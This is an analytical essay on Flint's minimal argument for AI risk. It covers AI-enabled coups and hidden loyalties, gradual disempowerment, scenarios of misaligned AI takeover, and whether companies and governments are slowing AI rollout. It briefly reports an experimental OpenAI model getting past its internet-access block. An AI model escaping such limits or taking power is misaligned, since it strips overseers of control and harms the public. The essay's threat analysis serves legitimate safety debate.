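Each of these makes the others easier. For example, a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could create hidden loyalties that no outside auditor could detect. The leader also wouldn't have to automate a whole army first. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from stepping in.

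Most dictatorships end eventually, because dictators die or lose their supporters. Forethought thinks AI could let a ruler stay in power indefinitely and pursue the same goals far into the future. If such a ruler also came to dominate other countries, this could be an existential catastrophe without extinction, because nearly everybody would have permanently lost any say in the future. Humanity's total power might still be higher than ever. Under Flint's argument, that is a gain in human power and a general reason to be nervous, but the argument provides no way to distinguish this outcome from one where everybody shares the benefits.

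Most of the safeguards Forethought proposes are meant to keep several people or groups involved. It says developers should train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, let auditors check it for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with more than one outside group. It also says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure nobody controls enough of it to seize power alone. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but Forethought thinks they would still help, because many people would try to seize power only if they saw an easy chance.

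The hardest safeguard to accept is Forethought's proposal that military AI should refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. This would give the machines the same ability to refuse that soldiers have now. But it also means building weapons that can disobey their commanders, which will alarm people whose main fear is losing control of AI.

A commenter on the report objected that preventing coups might not be a good idea. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a takeover by a person would destroy only a tenth of it. Suppose also that a coup would end the race to build AI, and with it the danger of an AI takeover. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 30%, the expected loss is 30% of the future's value without a coup and 10% with one. On these assumptions, anyone who puts that chance above 10% should prefer the coup.

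The objection's weak assumption is that a coup would remove the danger from AI. Someone replied that a person planning a coup has to trust AI with the weapons and can't easily get people to check it, since most people would oppose the plan. So a coup would give misaligned AI an unusually good opportunity to take over. And if the AI handed power back to its human leader, it was probably well aligned to begin with. If the real chance of an AI takeover in such a case was 5%, the coup made things worse even on the objector's figures. The one-tenth figure is also only a supposition, and it could be much too low if the ruler were cruel enough.

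### Who could refuse

Suppose a president tells Flint's court to jail a rival on an invented charge. A prosecutor has to bring the case, clerks have to process it, a judge has to convict and guards have to lock the cell. Any of them could refuse, delay or call a journalist. In a fully automated court, the result depends on how the software handles the order, and therefore on whoever set it up. People could also lose power gradually, without a corrupt president. A company might want a town's water supply, the court might apply rules that other software had written, and no official would be there to see the result and be horrified.

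Flint cautions that human building-blocks generally can't steer or stop their system. That is certainly true of one clerk, whom the court could replace within days, but much less true of all the clerks together, because in Flint's own example the court stops when everyone is missing. The post draws no conclusion about refusal from this. Kulveit and colleagues do, as does Forethought, and their arguments rely on many people being able to refuse at once.

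Flint's argument concerns future systems with no people in them, but a court could lose the protection of clerks who can refuse unlawful orders well before it reached that point. Suppose 20 of a court's 100 clerks would carry out an unlawful order from the president. If the court needs 60 clerks to function, the president can't get the order carried out. If software does most of the work and the court needs only five clerks, the president can choose them from the 20 who are willing.

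This protection has never been very reliable. Dictators have easily found judges to convict their opponents, and people who might refuse together often don't know that others feel the same way. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states run by people have done appalling things, but argue that those states still needed a living, working population, which limited how badly they could treat everyone for long.

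In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People form movements and fight over new technology, sometimes before it arrives. Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious conflict, which could slow the process, reverse it or change its course in unexpected ways.

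This is a fair criticism of how smooth the stories are, though Kulveit and colleagues did ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Critch's version with the automated banks also includes opposition, but it comes too late. Conflict wouldn't necessarily protect people either, since strikes give employers another reason to buy machines and unrest gives governments another reason to automate their police.

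People's chances of keeping power depend heavily on when they object. Davidson thinks a gradual process would give them time to understand the problem and respond. But workers have the most leverage while they are still hard to replace, and they may see little reason to object then if AI is bringing them cheaper goods and shorter court queues. A secret coup would give them even less warning.

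## Whether the world is already responding, and what the argument justifies

Flint's third step, the case for intervention, is meant to answer readers who might accept that a fast gain in human power is dangerous but do nothing because they assume someone else is dealing with it. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* cites as evidence the speed at which companies were rolling out machine learning in 2021. As far as Flint could tell, that speed depended on the supply of inputs and the demand for the systems. Nobody seemed to be holding it below the economic default rate, the speed that supply and demand alone would produce.

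Flint asks readers to imagine nuclear weapons spreading in the same way, as fast as manufacturers could make them and customers would buy them. They would spread at that rate automatically if humanity had organised nothing. It would be an odd coincidence if a wise and well-organised humanity had studied every possible rate and settled on exactly the same one.

If AI were spreading more slowly than the market allowed, that wouldn't prove that anyone was managing it well. Flint says the reason might be "haphazard regulation on top of haphazard AI development".

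### How much the pace of rollout proves

This is an inference from evidence to its likely cause. As an invented example, suppose 200 civilisations are developing AI and half of them coordinate on a safe pace. AI rolls out at the default rate in 95 of the 100 uncoordinated civilisations, and in 10 of the coordinated ones, which find that rate the wisest. An observer who sees the default rate is looking at one of those 105 civilisations, 95 of which are uncoordinated. The observer started at even odds and should now be about 90% sure that nobody is coordinating.

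The observer's confidence depends mostly on the figure of 10, which may be too low. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, who would like people to judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it runs on time and doesn't crash. Airlines add flights about as quickly as passengers and aircraft allow. Regulators make flying safe by certifying planes and pilots, and mostly leave the number of flights to the market. If 50 of the coordinated civilisations handled AI this way, the observer's confidence would fall to 66%.

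Flint anticipated something like this and asked why a civilisation able to choose its pace would leave it unchanged. The question is harder to answer for AI than for airlines. There's little reason to want fewer planes once they're safe, but Flint's worry about AI is the speed itself, and certifying each new model wouldn't slow the total gain in power.

The default rate is also hard to determine because nobody can observe it. A company that delays a product for fear of lawsuits is responding to an ordinary incentive, so the delay belongs to the default rate. A delay because the company's staff are frightened of the product counts as restraint, but it looks the same from outside.

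### Restraint by governments and companies

Since 2021, several things have happened that might count as a gap, or as evidence about whether people can create one.

| Event | Effect on the pace of rollout | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, from October 2022 | Slows China more than the world as a whole | Rivalry |
| US order cutting off foreign access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Took both models offline for nearly three weeks | Rivalry, with some concern about misuse |
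| Anthropic's limits on its Mythos models, from April 2026 | Delayed similar abilities for most customers by about two months | Safety |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Small; the second lasted 11 days | Safety |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Little direct effect | Safety |
| Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, February 2026 | Removed a possible future brake | Rivalry |
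| AI companies' call for a slower pace, September 2026 | None yet | Safety |
| Lawsuit over that call, September 2026 | Could discourage a joint slowdown | Value for paying customers |

The motive matters because Flint is looking for the ability to choose a pace for the sake of safety and long-term benefit. A country that restricts chip sales to stay ahead of a rival is trying to slow the rival down, usually to avoid having to slow down itself.

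The June order is a more complicated case. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that on 12 June Washington told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, the government was worried about a way round the safeguards on hacking tasks, which Anthropic considered a narrow problem. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The same day, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Flint's comparison has become less eccentric, but the government's stated fear was that Chinese or Russian agencies would misuse the models, and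 it had no view on how quickly the world as a whole should get them.

The state laws are meant to promote safety, but none of them sets a speed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, a first for a state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Three states with different deadlines look rather like the haphazard regulation Flint had in mind.

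They also look a little like the early stages of airline regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in 2023, that 11 other companies followed, and that lawmakers later built on these frameworks. This is a kind of coordination, but it covers paperwork and procedures rather than the pace of AI development.

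### Companies slowing down alone

The clearest cases of restraint for safety came from single companies. In April 2026, Anthropic said it didn't plan to make a model called Claude Mythos Preview generally available until it had better ways to block dangerous outputs. The software developer Simon Willison, who wasn't one of the trusted partners given access, thought the security risks were credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. By June, Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the restriction now limits who may use which abilities instead of delaying release, and only vetted organisations get the version with fewer blocks on cybersecurity and biology.

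OpenAI slowed development as well as release. In August it couldn't rule out that its forthcoming model Astra would reach "critical" hacking ability, the level at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI's own rules then required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described a training pause later that month. In September, an experimental model got past a block on internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. That pause ended after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

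Eleven days is 3% of a year, and a company that has just lost control of its own software has good commercial reasons to stop and fix it. Still, OpenAI stopped when no law required it to and competitors were close behind.

Anthropic had decided in February that it couldn't promise as much. Its earlier policy said it would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops this commitment, citing a collective action problem in which everyone would be better off if all were careful, but each loses by being careful alone. It argues that if one company stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

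The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund note that a footnote let Anthropic relax its protections if competitors didn't match them, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They also argue that the old policy created an awkward incentive, since a company that has to stop when its model crosses a line has a reason not to notice the crossing. Dropping the promise probably changed the pace of development very little, but it is good evidence about why the pace is what it is, because a company founded on concern about AI had concluded that it couldn't depart far from the market's pace.

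Flint thought civilisation either couldn't coordinate on a rate of development or didn't understand which rates were best. The second problem would have made it hard to decide how fast to go even if the industry had been perfectly united. Anthropic (2026) gave an example of it when announcing the new policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the danger is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the danger is high, and more powerful models are already available by the time a proper laboratory trial is finished.

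### Companies slowing down together

In September 2026 the AI companies publicly tried to solve the coordination problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing advanced AI on the 12th. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that all four of the biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", which is a clear statement of the gap between Flint's two rates.

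The firm commitments were narrower. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the easiest, followed by shared testing before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself was harder, and a general slowdown or pause was the hardest. The last two are the ones that would directly change Flint's rate.

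Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that rivals harm consumers by agreeing that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". That is almost Flint's definition of the gap, but he sees the market's rate as what happens when nobody is steering, while the plaintiffs treat it as something customers are entitled to.

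The suit doesn't show that there was a binding deal. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, including one from July in which senior employees at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing itself down. If they are right about the law, companies can't legally agree to slow down together, which they say would work, and are left with slowing down alone, which they say competition prevents. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman didn't think the companies needed to wait for one, and President Trump rejected the calls for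 regulation.

By late 2026 there was a gap at least some of the time, and Flint's premise no longer held as stated. How reassuring this is depends on how often uncoordinated civilisations produce gaps by accident, through security scares, local laws or a setback at one company. Using the invented numbers again, suppose 60 of the 100 uncoordinated civilisations and 90 of the 100 coordinated ones would show a gap. Seeing a gap then raises the chance of coordination only from 50% to 60%.

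Flint's conclusion has held up better than the premise. In 2021 Flint had to infer the lack of coordination from the pace of rollout. The companies now describe the problem themselves, so a reader doesn't need to know the default rate to accept that nobody has coordinated on a safe pace.

### Whether anything would help

The last step, the case for action, is the shortest, and Flint admits to having little to say about it. People could do a great many things about AI, and if even one would help slightly, then something can be done. To deny this, a pessimist would need a watertight proof that no possible action would help, and nobody understands AI development deeply enough to give one. Flint thinks there might be such a proof for the heat death of the universe, but sees some room for doubt even there.

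This is a good answer to fatalism, and events have supported it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. But six months later, OpenAI paused some of its training.

But an effective action could exist without anyone finding it. Flint replies that this is the same pessimism, since it implies that every way of searching would fail. That answers only people who say success is impossible, and most doubters say it's unlikely. Suppose there are 100 possible policies, each with an independent 5% chance of helping. The chance that at least one would help is more than 99%. Someone who can try only three, and has no idea which are best, has a 14% chance of picking at least one that would help.

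An action that is "even a little bit effective" passes Flint's test, but it might use money or talent that would do more good against pandemics. Flint also suggests that a person can always make the issue their top priority in life and be willing to give up everything else for it. Justifying that would require a much stronger argument than the claim that some action would help.

Some attempts could also make things worse. Anthropic says it dropped its promise because pausing alone might leave the world less safe by letting less careful companies take the lead. The company has an obvious interest in believing this, but it could still be true. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful companies in one country write the rules for everyone. Sharing the best models among several groups, one of the safeguards against coups,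 would give more people access to dangerous abilities. By Flint's reasoning, some of the many possible actions are also bound to do harm, and it would take a watertight proof to show otherwise. His argument that helpful actions exist doesn't identify which ones they are.

Biologists once slowed their own research without a treaty, with mixed results. Researchers who had modified bird flu so that it spread between ferrets wanted to publish their methods, and an American advisory board recommended leaving out the key details. Many scientists in the field voluntarily stopped this kind of work until the argument settled, and the board eventually reversed its position and the paper came out. But these were scientists, not companies competing for customers. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, discussed the case in August 2021 and thought that institutions set up by researchers would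 be much worse than states at binding companies, which Shah expected to create most of the risk from AI.

### What readers made of it

Shah (2021) reviewed Flint's post in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of alignment research, and reduced it to four claims, one for each of Flint's steps. The third is that nobody has made a considered judgement about how best to roll AI out. Shah saw room to quibble but thought that "this sort of argument basically works".

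Shah's wording of the third claim is harder to refute than Flint's. It doesn't mention the default rate, so a training pause or a state law isn't enough to disprove it. A critic would have to show that somebody had thought the whole matter through and acted on their conclusion.

Shah also qualified his approval, saying that the argument establishes only that AI risk is worth looking into. To justify what people do about the risk, particularly alignment research, Shah wanted "significantly more specific and detailed arguments". Carlsmith's is one such argument. Flint's gives no reason to prefer alignment research, a speed limit on AI development, or an audit law over the other two.

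LessWrong's users were less enthusiastic. The site's retrospective vote on posts from 2021 drew 238 voters. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* ranks 149 posts, starting from zero, and lists Flint's at number 116 and Critch's story about automated companies at number 19. The vote measured how good or important readers thought a post was, not whether its argument was sound. Many of those readers had already worried about AI for years, so they had little use for a minimal argument for starting to worry.
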